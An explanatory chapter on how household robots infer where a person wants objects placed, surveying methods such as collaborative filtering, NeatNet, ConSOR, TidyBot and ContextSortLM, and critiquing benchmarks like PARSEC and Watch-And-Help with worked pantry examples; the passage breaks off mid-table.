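To work out from Ana's shelves where a new jar of pasta sauce should go, a robot also needs to know something about how people group food. Researchers have drawn this knowledge from other people's arrangements and from the meanings of words. The best-known methods date from 2015 to 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

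### Borrowing from people with similar habits

Collaborative filtering, which online services use to recommend films, predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applies it to shelves. People rate pairs of objects, giving 1 to a pair that belongs on the same shelf and 0 to a pair that belongs apart. Pair ratings are easier to reuse in another home than object positions, because homes have different numbers of shelves.

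Suppose a robot has already seen Ben's pantry and that of Eve, who sorts by meal as Ana does. Ana has no pasta sauce yet, so two of her ratings are missing:

| Pair | Ben | Eve | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread and jam | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bread and pasta | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| peanut butter and jam | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sauce and pasta | 0 | 1 | ? |
| sauce and jam | 1 | 0 | ? |

The method fills the gaps with a formula:

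predicted rating = μ + b(pair) + b(user) + s(pair) · t(user)

μ is the average of all known ratings. The two b terms correct for pairs that most people keep together and for users who like to keep most things together. The terms s and t are short lists of numbers that represent taste. The software adjusts these values until the formula reproduces the known ratings as closely as possible.

In this example, one number is enough for each s and t. The average of Ben's and Eve's ratings is 0.6, and neither needs a user correction. Let t be 1 for Eve and −1 for Ben. For sauce and pasta, a pair correction of −0.1 and an s of 0.5 give 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for Eve and 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for Ben, as in the table. Ana's known ratings match Eve's, so her t is also 1. The formula then predicts 1 for sauce and pasta and 0 for sauce and jam, so the jar goes with the pasta.

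With more objects, the predictions can conflict. Someone may want pasta with rice and pasta with sauce, but not rice with sauce. The software therefore treats the objects as a network in which the ratings are the strengths of the links. It divides the network into as many groups as it needs, up to the number of shelves, while cutting the weakest links it can.

Abdo and colleagues had 1,284 people online rate pairs drawn from 22 kinds of groceries. Given 20 of a new user's ratings, the method predicted the rest with an average F1 score of 0.63. Predicting the average rating across people scored 0.45. When the software picked informative pairs to ask about, eight ratings were enough for a score of 0.60.

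In a second test, 15 people each sorted 17 grocery items onto up to six shelves. The researchers removed some items, and the software had to use the placement of the rest to work out where the missing ones belonged. It misplaced 19% of the missing items when one had been removed and 41% when ten had. Using the average person's ratings instead gave error rates of 36% and 54%.

The researchers also gave this task to 15 people who had never met the owners of the shelves. These participants misplaced 7% of the items when two were missing and 33% when ten were. People cannot fully infer a stranger's habits from partly empty shelves, so a good system should not be expected to score 100% on a benchmark built on real arrangements. In 25 runs with a real PR2 robot, which had to return two items each time, the software chose the right shelf for 82% of the items.

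Collaborative filtering cannot make predictions for an object that nobody has rated. For such objects, Abdo and colleagues used the product categories of online shops to find similar objects, so that a rating for pepper could be used for salt. The method made no prediction for bread and sweets because the shop catalogues had no usable match.

### Describing a person with a few numbers

NeatNet, the neural network by Kapelyukh and Johns, also learns from other people, but it predicts exact positions. Its encoder takes the identity and position of every object in a person's layout and produces a short list of numbers, called the preference vector. Its decoder takes this vector and a list of objects and produces a position for each object.

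During training, the network learns to compress each person's layout into the vector and reconstruct the layout from it. The vector is too short to store every position separately, so the reconstruction is most accurate when the vector encodes facts that affect many objects, such as whether the person is left-handed. When Kapelyukh and Johns limited the vector to two numbers and plotted the users, left- and right-handed people formed separate clusters in the table-setting task, although the network had received no handedness labels.

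To test the method on a new object, they hid one item of a person's table setting and measured how far the predicted position was from the real one:

| Prediction | Cup | Fork | Knife | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position in other people's settings | 11.4 cm | 15.1 cm | 13.5 cm | 1.6 cm |
| NeatNet with a neutral vector | 13.2 cm | 15.0 cm | 13.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| NeatNet with the person's own vector | 5.7 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.4 cm | 2.0 cm |

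The person's own vector made a large difference for the fork and the knife but no useful difference for the plate, which nearly everyone puts in the same place. A system that had learned nothing about its user would therefore score highly on a benchmark made up mostly of plates.

For objects absent from its training data, NeatNet uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. To place a laptop on a desk, it used the positions of the person's computer, monitor and keyboard, and users rated the result 9.16 out of 10. A simpler program put the laptop next to the most similar object, the desktop computer, which was under the desk, and users rated that placement 1.70.

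### Using what words mean

A robot may have no record of a person's past arrangements, only a partly filled room. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) trains a neural network for this case. The network receives a word embedding for each object and a number identifying the container that holds it, and computes a point for every object, placed or not. Training moves the points of two objects closer together if they share a container in the finished room and further apart if they don't. The robot then puts each unplaced object in the container whose contents have points closest, on average, to the object's own.

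The points depend on the whole room, so the same object can be grouped with different objects in different rooms. A cloth and a pot may belong together in one room but not in another, depending on how the objects already there are grouped.

The researchers generated their rooms from four rules: group objects by type, group them by shop category, group them by how people handle them, or put one of everything in each container. They did not give the network the names of the rules. It placed every object correctly in 98–100% of rooms with new arrangements of familiar objects, and in 91–100% of rooms with ten unfamiliar kinds of object.

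Collaborative filtering got 89–93% on the first three rules, even though it was told which rule applied, and 0% on the fourth. If each of three lunchboxes should hold one apple and one sandwich, for example, the robot cannot tell from a rating for "apple and sandwich" which apple goes with which sandwich. The language model GPT-3 solved 4–41% of the rooms, depending on the rule, but it is too old for this result to say much about current models.

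ConSOR also assumes that every object already in a container is where the user wants it. That is reasonable when the robot is putting groceries away in a pantry, but in a living room it would first have to work out which objects are out of place.

*TidyBot* relies on a language model for its knowledge of objects. The user gives a few placements in text, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarizes these as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes go in the closet. In a separate step, the model gets only the rule and a list of new objects, and chooses a place for each.

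The researchers wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for every place, which makes 672 new objects to place in all. They compared several versions:

| What the language model had to work with | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, without writing a rule | 78.5% |
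| Examples, after writing a rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

The model was a 2022 version of GPT-3. Its rules failed most often because they only listed the example objects, which doesn't show where to put new ones. It also sometimes merged a top and a bottom drawer into "drawers". A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and the last row suggests how much it could gain on this benchmark.

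On a real robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects. The language model chose the right place for every object that the overhead cameras had located, so the failures came from perception and handling. The rule also made objects easier to recognise, because the robot only had to identify broad categories such as "light clothes". Its image classifier was right 95.5% of the time with the rule's categories, compared with 70.7% when it chose among the names of individual objects.

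Ana can read a rule written in words, unlike NeatNet's vector. If the robot wrongly infers that she keeps jars together, she can correct the rule instead of rearranging her shelves until the robot infers a different one.

### Rules, paid workers and real homes

ConSOR and TidyBot scored highly on arrangements that follow rules chosen by researchers. Such arrangements are easy to make and have a definite right answer, so they are a good test of whether a system can recover a rule from examples, but they cannot show whether people follow such rules. ConSOR was also trained on the same four rules it was tested on, which makes its score of 98–100% less surprising.

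For their benchmark PARSEC, Ramachandruni and Chernova had 72 paid online workers each arrange six different sets of objects in a picture of one piece of furniture, such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. They compared five workers' fridges with those of two invented users who followed written rules. The workers were less consistent from one arrangement to the next, and differed from each other in less regular ways. This comparison covered only one fridge and two invented users, but on PARSEC as a whole, none of the four methods, in the versions tested, put more than 44% of objects where the worker had.

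Not all of this disorder reflects preference. A worker who puts the peanut butter on a different shelf the second time may be happy with either, or may just be clicking quickly. Workers also never have to live with the result, so they don't have to find the jar the next morning or keep the knives away from a toddler. The same applies to NeatNet's users, who were recruited through social media and spent about five minutes each in a simulator, and to the simulated table settings collected for *DegustaBot* (Newman and Gupta, 2024).

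Layouts from people's own homes would show how they arrange things when the result matters to them. Abdo and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Cha and others that tried to predict where people keep things in their own homes, but none of the four methods was originally tested on such data. Comparing people's habits across homes is hard because no two homes contain the same objects and shelves. A home's layout may also reflect compromises between people who share a kitchen, or decisions that nobody has reconsidered in years.

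| Source of examples | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written by researchers | Whether a system can recover a known rule | Whether people follow such rules |
| Layouts by paid workers | How much people differ, with the same objects and shelves | Whether they would live with the result |
| Layouts from people's own homes | What people keep to in daily life | Which habit is whose in a shared home, or why a thing is where it is |

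A benchmark designer could combine the last two approaches by photographing Ana's real pantry, asking her where a new jar should go, and checking where the jar is a week later. If the two places differ, the designer has to decide which one counts as her preference.

### Asking people for their reasons

The same layout can also have several explanations. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, released in December 2025, tried to measure the explanations directly. Its researchers had 63 people arrange objects in two simulated rooms, a kitchen and a living room, and then rate how far they agreed with twelve statements. The statements covered four reasons for putting something in a place:

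- Spatial practicality: it fits well there.
- Habitual convenience: the person uses it often and wants it within reach.
- Semantic coherence: it is near things with a similar purpose or things people use with it.
- Commonsense appropriateness: most people would expect to find it there.

The answers fell roughly into these four groups, although some statements overlapped. People who gave more weight to the first three reasons were more satisfied with their arrangements. A typical step up in the rating for spatial practicality or semantic coherence was associated with about three times the odds of greater satisfaction. The link was weaker for common sense and could be due to chance. These are correlations between people's opinions of their own work, and someone who likes how they arranged a kitchen may agree with any positive statement about it.

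Participants agreed very little on where objects should go. The average overlap between two people's arrangements, measured as the number of placements they shared divided by the number of distinct placements either of them made, was 0.27. At that level, two people arranging ten objects would put about four in the same place. Agreement was somewhat higher in the kitchen than in the living room.

The researchers then used the reasons to control a planning program. Each possible arrangement X gets a score from 0 to 1 for each reason, and the program looks for the arrangement with the highest weighted total:

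R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

The weights w come from the person's questionnaire. Suppose only convenience and coherence count. As a place for Ana's sauce, the upper shelf scores 0.9 for convenience and 0.4 for coherence, and the lower shelf, where the pasta is, scores 0.5 and 0.8. If Ana weights convenience at 0.3 and coherence at 0.7, the upper shelf totals 0.55 and the lower 0.71, so the jar goes with the pasta. If she hurts her back and no longer wants to bend down, she can reverse the weights. The upper shelf then totals 0.75 and the lower 0.59, so the jar goes on the upper shelf.

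With a hidden vector, Ana would have to supply new examples to make this change, because she would not know which number stands for bending down. A robot with explicit weights can also give her a reason for a placement, and she can dispute that reason.

However, the four weights leave out a lot. The program estimates which objects belong together from the participants as a group, so if Ana and Ben had the same weights, it would give them the same pantry even if they would group objects differently. In their comments, people also mentioned reasons that the weights don't cover, such as looks and the wishes of others in the household.

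In a small test with four selected participants, the program put nine, eight, six and four of ten objects where the person had. In both living-room cases, it put a cushion in a decorative bowl, while the person had put it on the sofa. The researchers did not rerun the program with equal weights or another person's weights, so it is unclear how much the personal weights contributed to even the best result.

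### Giving the robot someone else's examples

When a robot uses a language model, it is even harder to tell whether it has learned a person's preferences, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about where people keep things. If the robot puts Ana's sauce with her pasta, it may have inferred from her earlier arrangements that she sorts by meal, or it may put sauce with pasta in every pantry.

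TidyBot's test without examples gives a partial answer. The model placed 45.6% of the objects correctly using general knowledge alone and 91.2% with examples, compared with roughly 30% for random guessing, so it was clearly using the examples. But examples can show both how a user groups objects and where each group goes. If a user's oranges are in the black box, the robot learns that fruit goes there. It can then put an apple in the same box without learning anything unusual about the user, since most people keep fruit together. The test without examples removes both kinds of information at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from learning a personal way of grouping things.

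TidyBot also provides direct evidence that a model's general habits of placing objects interfere with following a particular user's preferences. When the model placed objects without first writing a rule, its choices were generally sensible but did not always match those preferences.

A better control is to give the robot another user's examples and still score it against the first user's arrangement. Suppose the sauce and the rice are missing from Ana's pantry. One robot learns habits from the examples, and the other sorts by meal whatever it sees:

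| Examples the robot gets | Robot that learns the habit | Robot that always sorts by meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 2 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct |
| Ben's | 1 of 2 correct | 2 of 2 correct |

The two robots look equally good when given Ana's own examples. When given Ben's instead, the first robot puts the sauce with the other jars, which is wrong for Ana, and its score falls. The second robot behaves as before, so the fall in score distinguishes the two. The rice can't distinguish them because Ana and Ben keep it in the same place.

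The designer has to choose the other user carefully. Eve and Ana have the same habits, so if Eve supplied the examples, the score would not fall even for a robot that learned perfectly. If the examples came from someone who sorts by meal but has the two shelves the other way round, the score would drop to zero even though the robot had identified the right grouping. Scoring the groups separately from the shelves would reveal this.

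A drop in score also shows only that the examples affect the result. A program that puts each new object next to the most similar old one would lose points too, without inferring any reason for the earlier arrangement.

No study of a language model that arranges household objects seems to have run this control. The closest results come from other methods. NeatNet's average error rose from 2.6 cm to about 11 cm with a neutral vector, which shows that it depends on information about the person, but this test did not use another user's vector. Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023) did switch users in *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*. Their robot used collaborative filtering, and it took a mug to the kitchen based on one user's preferences and to the living room based on another's. They demonstrated this with one object and did not measure whether either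 user would have been satisfied.

The control could be run properly with existing data. PARSEC has 72 people spread over 15 settings, so for nearly every person, a few others arranged things on the same shelves.

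## Scoring a predicted arrangement against a person's own

After Ana has arranged her pantry, a benchmark can hide part of it and check whether a robot would put the missing items where she did. Ramachandruni and Chernova tested seven methods this way on PARSEC. They then asked 108 people which of the resulting layouts matched what the user wanted, and these people did not always favour the method with the best score.

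### 432 arrangements and 110,000 test items

For PARSEC, 72 online workers made 432 arrangements, six each, with 93 kinds of object. The 15 environments were versions of a kitchen pantry, a bathroom cabinet, a bedroom dresser, a fridge and a display shelf. Each set of objects included some random ones, and workers left out anything they considered irrelevant. PARSEC tests only the objects they placed, so a robot never has to decide whether an object belongs in the environment.

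Software turns the arrangements into test items in three steps:

1. It picks one of a worker's six arrangements as the target.
2. It gives the robot the other five as examples of the worker's habits.
3. It removes some or all of the objects from the target and asks the robot to put them back.

Removing different objects each time gives about 110,000 items, or roughly 255 per arrangement, but they provide much less evidence than 110,000 independent items would. One item might remove the bread and jam from Ana's pantry, and another the bread and rice. The robot sees the same five earlier pantries both times, and the bread has the same correct place, so a robot that has misunderstood her habits will probably get the bread wrong twice. The second item therefore adds little evidence to the first.

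*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of independent items that such a set is worth:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N items are equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the average number of items per person and ρ is the correlation between scores on items from the same person. Ramachandruni and Chernova do not report ρ, but if it is 0.3, the roughly 3,507 items behind their published scores are equivalent to 229 independent ones. Using all 110,000 items would raise this only to about 240, the limit for 72 people at that correlation (72 / 0.3), so the benchmark would need more people to provide more evidence.

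Correlation between scores can greatly increase the margin of error. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has groups of about 45 similar questions, and scores within a group correlate at about 0.9. The benchmark therefore provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. With this correlation included, the margin of error for a model that gets 75% right grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and three leading models that scored within a point of each other cannot be ranked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard error that accounts for such groups. In a benchmark like PARSEC, each person should count as a group.

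People's inconsistency also limits how high a score can go. The workers arranged their fridges less consistently than the invented users did. A method can place everything correctly for an invented user once it finds their rule, such as "Put produce on the middle shelf", but even a perfect understanding of a real worker's habits would not predict every exception.

### Counting the mistakes

PARSEC compares the robot's layout with the worker's in three ways:

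- Placement accuracy is the share of the objects the robot had to place that are on the same surface as in the worker's layout.
- Scene edit distance, a measure that Ramachandruni and colleagues used for ConSOR, is the smallest number of objects someone would have to move to turn the robot's layout into the worker's.
- The number of incorrectly grouped objects is the smallest number someone would have to move so that the same objects share a surface as in the worker's layout, whichever surface that is.

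Suppose the robot has to fill an empty pantry with all six items, and Ana's layout is the target. The software can count grouping errors by comparing the robot's upper shelf with each of Ana's two shelves and keeping the match that needs fewer moves.

| Robot's layout | Placement accuracy | Edit distance | Incorrectly grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's pantry | 4/6 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara's alphabetical pantry | 4/6 | 2 | 2 |
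| Ana's pantry with the shelves swapped | 0/6 | 6 | 0 |
| Everything on the upper shelf | 3/6 | 3 | 3 |

If a robot groups everything by meal, as Ana does, but swaps her shelves, its accuracy is lower than if it had put everything on one shelf. The grouping count corrects this. None of the measures distinguishes Ben's pantry from Cara's, because each has two items out of place.

Whether a swap is a serious mistake depends on the furniture and the person. On identical shelves, PARSEC's workers paid more attention to which objects went together than to the exact shelf, and might keep their mugs on either the left or the right. But a fridge's vegetable drawer and door shelf are not interchangeable. Even in a plain pantry, someone who has trouble bending down would object to finding their everyday food on the lower shelf. A benchmark should therefore report both counts.

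The grouping count can never exceed the edit distance, because restoring Ana's exact layout also restores her groups. If a program put six items on two shelves at random, the edit distance would average 3 and the grouping count about 2.1. The gap between the two counts tends to close as the furniture fills up, because the objects already there determine which shelf is which. When the furniture started out empty or nearly empty, Ramachandruni and Chernova found lower grouping counts than edit distances, and took this as a sign that the methods group objects better than they choose surfaces. They may be right, but they would need to compare the methods with random placement to show it.

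### ContextSortLM and its rivals

Ramachandruni and Chernova's own method, ContextSortLM, uses the language model GPT-4 and works in four steps:

1. The software rewrites each of the five earlier arrangements as short commands in the style of a computer program, such as one that puts the jam on the upper shelf.
2. For each arrangement, GPT-4 writes a rule about where things go, much as in TidyBot.
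3. GPT-4 merges the five rules into one structured summary. The summary refers to the surfaces that actually exist and can list several places for the same kind of object.
4. GPT-4 receives the summary, the current contents written as commands, and lists of the surfaces and the missing objects. It then writes the commands that place those objects.

The last two steps help when a person's earlier arrangements conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a user had kept peanut butter in several places. It should go on the shelf that already holds the bread, because this user tends to keep sandwich ingredients and snacks together.

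The summary can also mislead. If someone once left a mug in the fridge, the summary may list this mistake as a habit. When the furniture was already full of objects, ContextSortLM sometimes relied too much on the summary and grouped things that did not belong together.

Here are the results for new users in environments that the trained methods had seen before:

| Method | Uses earlier arrangements | Uses current contents | Accuracy |
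|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | yes | yes | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, non-interactive | yes | yes | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | one, picked at random | no | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | no | yes | 0.37 |
| Collaborative filtering | yes | no | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | yes | no | 0.28 |
| Extended collaborative filtering | yes | yes | 0.23 |

APRICOT normally asks the user questions, but this version writes a single description of the user's preferences from the five arrangements. The top three methods all use GPT-4 and had no training on PARSEC, so GPT-4's general knowledge of household objects evidently helped a lot. They used the June 2023 version, and a current model might well do better. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* has since reported 0.61 for a different method, a small gain for a benchmark with 72 people.

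The trained methods scored low partly because they had too little data. NeatNet, for example, learned from about four other people in each environment, whereas its designers had trained it on 67. ConSOR could learn from all the environments together. When Ramachandruni and Chernova tested it on a type of furniture absent from its training data, its accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.31.

They conclude that a robot does better if it combines a person's earlier arrangements with the current contents. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. ContextSortLM had five earlier arrangements and TidyBot-Random only one, so the extra examples may explain some of the difference. ContextSortLM had the lowest edit distance even when the furniture was empty. The extended version of collaborative filtering used both kinds of information and came last. Running ContextSortLM without the current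 contents would show how much they contribute.

### What 108 raters thought

To check the scores against human judgment, Ramachandruni and Chernova chose 36 test items, based on the preferences of 14 workers, for which the four best methods had produced four different layouts. Three new online raters judged each item. Each rater studied the worker's five earlier arrangements, wrote a summary of them, and then looked at the four layouts without being told which method had made each one. The rater marked any layout that perfectly matched the worker's preferences and ranked all four.

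PARSEC has three types of furniture: identical shelves in a single column, identical shelves in a grid, and furniture with different kinds of surface, such as a fridge. Each cell below gives a method's accuracy on the whole benchmark, followed by the share of raters who saw a perfect match:

| | ContextSortLM | APRICOT | TidyBot-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical shelves, column | 0.54 / 40.5% | 0.50 / 45.2% | 0.46 / 21.4% |
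| Identical shelves, grid | 0.57 / 37.8% | 0.50 / 43.2% | 0.40 / 27.0% |
| Different surfaces | 0.65 / 60.7% | 0.56 / 7.1% | 0.46 / 25.0% |

ContextSortLM has the best accuracy in every row, but more raters accepted APRICOT's layouts in the first two. The percentages work out to 19 raters against 17 for the column and 16 against 14 for the grid, so a couple of different raters could have reversed either result. In the third row, 17 raters accepted ContextSortLM's layouts and only two accepted APRICOT's. That difference is unlikely to be luck, even though groups of three raters judged the same item.

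A more serious conflict in the third row is between APRICOT and TidyBot-Random. APRICOT is well ahead on accuracy, yet seven raters accepted TidyBot-Random's layouts and only two accepted APRICOT's. (The paper's text has APRICOT ahead of TidyBot-Random among raters for all three types of furniture, which its own table contradicts.)

The two measures can rank methods differently because only accuracy gives partial credit. Suppose one method places four of six items correctly in each of two pantries, while another places all six correctly in the first and one in the second. The first method has the higher accuracy, 0.67 against 0.58, but only the second produced a pantry that Ana would leave alone. Ramachandruni and Chernova suspect that APRICOT puts too many similar objects together. They also found that raters tolerated most variations but objected to irrelevant things in places with a special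 purpose, such as the vegetable drawer, so one such mistake could spoil an otherwise good fridge layout.

The choice of items may matter too. Ramachandruni and Chernova picked 36 items on which all four methods differed, which left out the easy ones where the methods agree. They give accuracy only for the whole benchmark, so the results in the table come from different sets of items. Calculating accuracy on the same 36 items would be a simple way to check how much of the conflict comes from this choice.

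### Strangers guessing what someone wants

The raters had never met the workers, so their judgments are also guesses. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how well strangers guess in a different setting. They gave people a profile of someone who had taken an opinion survey and asked which of two answers that person had chosen. The majority of three guessers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, so replacing the strangers with it would not have helped. Five fridges are probably better evidence of how someone arranges a sixth than a profile is of their opinions, but a majority vote among strangers can still differ from the person's own answer.

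A rater may also be responding partly to how tidy a layout looks. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that when outsiders rated other people's conversations with recommendation software, many of the separately rated qualities merged into a single overall impression. If something similar happened in PARSEC, APRICOT's tendency to put similar objects together might have looked good to strangers when the shelves were plain, whether or not the worker liked it. The study's data cannot test this explanation, because no one asked the workers.

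On the grid shelves, 27.0% of raters answered that none of the four layouts was a perfect match. Some of them wrote that they could not tell what the worker wanted, so "none" can mean either that all four layouts were wrong or that the examples left the rater unsure. A designer would need to offer these as separate answers.

The other raters of the grid shelves were often generous. About 27 of them accepted at least one layout, and together they gave at least 40 approvals to the three methods in the table, so many must have accepted two or more. All the layouts differed, so at most one could have been identical to the worker's.

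### When one layout is the only right answer

PARSEC's three measures compare each prediction with a single recorded layout, so they treat one member of the rearrangement formula's S* as if it were the whole set. PARTNR's language model made a similar mistake when it accepted a cable only on the bed, but PARSEC's layout at least comes from the person whose arrangement is being predicted.

Suppose Ana doesn't mind which shelf the rice and the peanut butter are on, and picks a shelf for each at random. If she arranged the same six items again, she would put five of them where she did the first time, on average, for an accuracy of 0.83. A robot that knew exactly what she would accept could do no better, and the benchmark would count a sixth of its placements as mistakes. How much this lowers scores on PARSEC is unknown, because no worker arranged the same set of objects twice.

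A recorded position is better evidence for some objects than for others. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to rate how fixed the places of 15 household objects were, from 1 (random) to 5 (always the same). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets averaged at least 4.3, while phones, water bottles and notebooks averaged 3.8 or less. In a separate test, people favoured predictions tailored to the resident mainly for the objects that move about, while predictions based on what most people do still did well for the others.

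This is a problem for benchmarks because personal information helps most with the objects whose recorded place is the least reliable target. The study was about finding objects, and a phone can be found in many parts of the house even if its owner would like it kept in one place. A designer could still ask people how much each object's place matters to them and report scores separately for fixed and movable objects.

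### Asking the person who made the layout

Newman and Gupta asked people to rate their own simulated table settings. Each of 199 people laid five tables. After each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it was their preferred arrangement. The software then shifted and turned the setting by a random amount, and they rated it again. When the change was very small, the new rating stayed close to the old one 72.7% of the time. For changes up to ten times as large, that share fell to 19.9%.

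These ratings give a rough chance that a person would accept a layout at a given distance from their recorded one. Of the settings that Newman and Gupta's method predicted, 14.5% were within the smallest distance of the person's own and 53.2% within the largest. But the ratings cover only variations on one setting. A completely different setting that the person likes just as much would be far from the recorded one, so it would count as a failure on this scale.

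People can also find fault with their own arrangements, as some of Kapelyukh and Johns's test users did. For one scene of coloured shapes, exact copies of the users' own layouts received an average score of 7.50 out of 10, while NeatNet's versions averaged 8.25. A measure like PARSEC's would have given the copies a perfect score and penalized NeatNet for any object it put elsewhere.

PARSEC could have invited some of the original workers back and shown each of them four layouts in random order, without saying where each layout came from. The four would be the worker's own layout, the robot's, another worker's, and the worker's own with two shelves swapped. The worker would say whether they would keep each layout and, if not, what they would move.

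If a worker kept the robot's layout, all its differences from their own recorded layout would be acceptable, and the accuracy score would have been too low. If they wanted to change their own layout, either the target contained a mistake or they had changed their mind. Their response to the swapped version would show whether the exact shelf matters to them. The stranger's layout would help detect workers who accept layouts out of politeness, since a worker who accepts that one too may accept almost anything.

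Someone would have to repeat this for every new method, though, and after a year or two many of the workers would be hard to find. It would take less work to ask each person more questions when recording their layout. Ana could name every shelf that would do for each item, and say which items have to stay together. Software could then score any later method against all the layouts she would accept. Both questions are necessary, because if she says only that the bread and the jam can each go on either shelf, the software will also count it as correct to put them on different shelves, which she would not accept.

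## Handling demonstrations that fit more than one goal

A robot usually sees a few of Ana's placements rather than a full list of what she would accept, and several rules may fit them. Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to a pantry's owner sorting by meal, like Ana, and 50% to the owner sorting by container, like Ben. Suppose also that people follow their own rule for 90% of items.

If the robot sees peanut butter on the upper shelf, it learns nothing. Both rules put the jar there, so the odds stay at 50:50. If it sees bread there instead, that is 90% likely under Ana's rule and 10% likely under Ben's:

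P(Ana's rule | bread on upper shelf) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The odds are now 90:10. If the pasta sauce is also on the upper shelf, the two observations cancel out and the odds return to 50:50.

The 90% also depends on which rules the robot considers. Cara, who shelves alphabetically, and Dan, who keeps his everyday food on top, also have their bread on the upper shelf. If all four rules were equally likely at the start, seeing the bread there would raise the probability of Ana's rule only from 25% to 32%.

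Now suppose the robot considers only Ana's and Ben's rules, has seen one item, and has to place another. Its best guess is right this often:

| What the robot has seen | Placing the rice | Placing the pasta sauce |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter on the upper shelf | 90% | 50% |
| Bread on the upper shelf | 90% | 82% |

(The 82% is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because the owner may also break the rule.)

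The plausible rules all give the same answer for the rice, so testing the robot on it can't show whether the robot identified the right rule. A benchmark has to include items on which the rules disagree. A designer who hides one of the six pantry items at random will pick such an item only a third of the time. The designer can find these items before testing any robot by applying each plausible rule to every item and keeping those that get different answers.

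The examples matter as much as the test items. If the only example shows where the peanut butter goes, even a perfect reasoner would place the sauce correctly only half the time. Failing such an item reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning, so the item is a fair test only if the robot can ask for clarification or hold off on placing the sauce.

The same difficulty arises whenever software learns goals from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning takes what someone did and looks for a reward function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that would make that behaviour the best choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of reward functions that fit a given behaviour. The set is large, and it includes a function that scores every outcome as zero, because all behaviours are then equally good. Some differences between these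 functions, such as doubling every score, don't change any decision. Others lead to different behaviour in a new situation, as Ana's and Ben's rules do when the sauce arrives.

More evidence of the same kind may not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about someone's best behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that observations from sufficiently different environments can identify it for problems in which behaviour is partly random. A hundred visits to a pantry that holds only peanut butter, jam, pasta and rice would leave the robot at 50:50 between two goals, but seeing where a single loaf of bread goes would shift those odds.

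### Watching someone and then helping

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark in which an agent watches a simulated person do a chore once. The agent then helps that person reach the same goal in a different flat, in as few steps as possible.

A goal consists of two to eight predicates with counts, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Any plate counts toward the goal. The goals come from five activities, including laying the table and putting groceries in the fridge, and they vary with taste, such as whether someone sets out wine glasses or water glasses. The agent can see the true goals of the 1,011 training tasks. Each of the two test sets has 100 tasks with combinations of predicates that do not occur in training, and some of the helping takes place in two new flats.

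Puig and colleagues trained a network to infer the goal, and compared what it could do with different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| The last view of the demonstration | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Every view | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The person's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Watching the whole chore was more informative than seeing only the final view, probably because the final view does not show which objects the person moved. The bottom row also shows that the benchmark leaves little ambiguity about the goal. Only 30 kinds of predicate can appear in a goal, and the person wants exactly the same counts in the new flat, so the agent never has to decide whether someone who laid two plates wanted two or one for each guest.

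Each goal in the second test set combines two activities, which reduced precision to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. The simulated person completed 95.4% of these tasks alone but only 88.6% with the best helper. The help still saved time on average, as the person needed about 21% more steps alone. In another test, a capable helper with randomly chosen goals often undid the person's work, and the two conflicted in 40% of episodes.

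Twelve real people then worked with three of the helpers in 90 trials, and the helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person. But people coped better with the random goals: they worked on other parts of the task, whereas the simulated person kept competing for the disputed objects.

A follow-up, *NOPA* (2023), has the helper infer the goal while it is already helping. The helper may be unsure which objects the person needs, how many, or where they go, so it has to choose between waiting for more evidence and acting on a guess.

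### Inferring a preference from three demonstrations

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*) tests 290 preferences of three kinds. Seventy-five concern details of an action, such as how full to fill a cup. Another 135 concern choices, such as whether eggs go in the fridge or the pantry, and 80 concern the order of steps.

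Each of the 5,000 test items contains three demonstrations from various rooms and tasks, a new room, and a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple". The demonstrations show several habits at once, and the agent has to work out which of them matters for the instruction. The main experiments cover choices and order. Here is how often two models from earlier in 2026 named the right preference, with and without the demonstrations:

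| | GPT-5.5, from an exact written record | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video |
|---|---|---|
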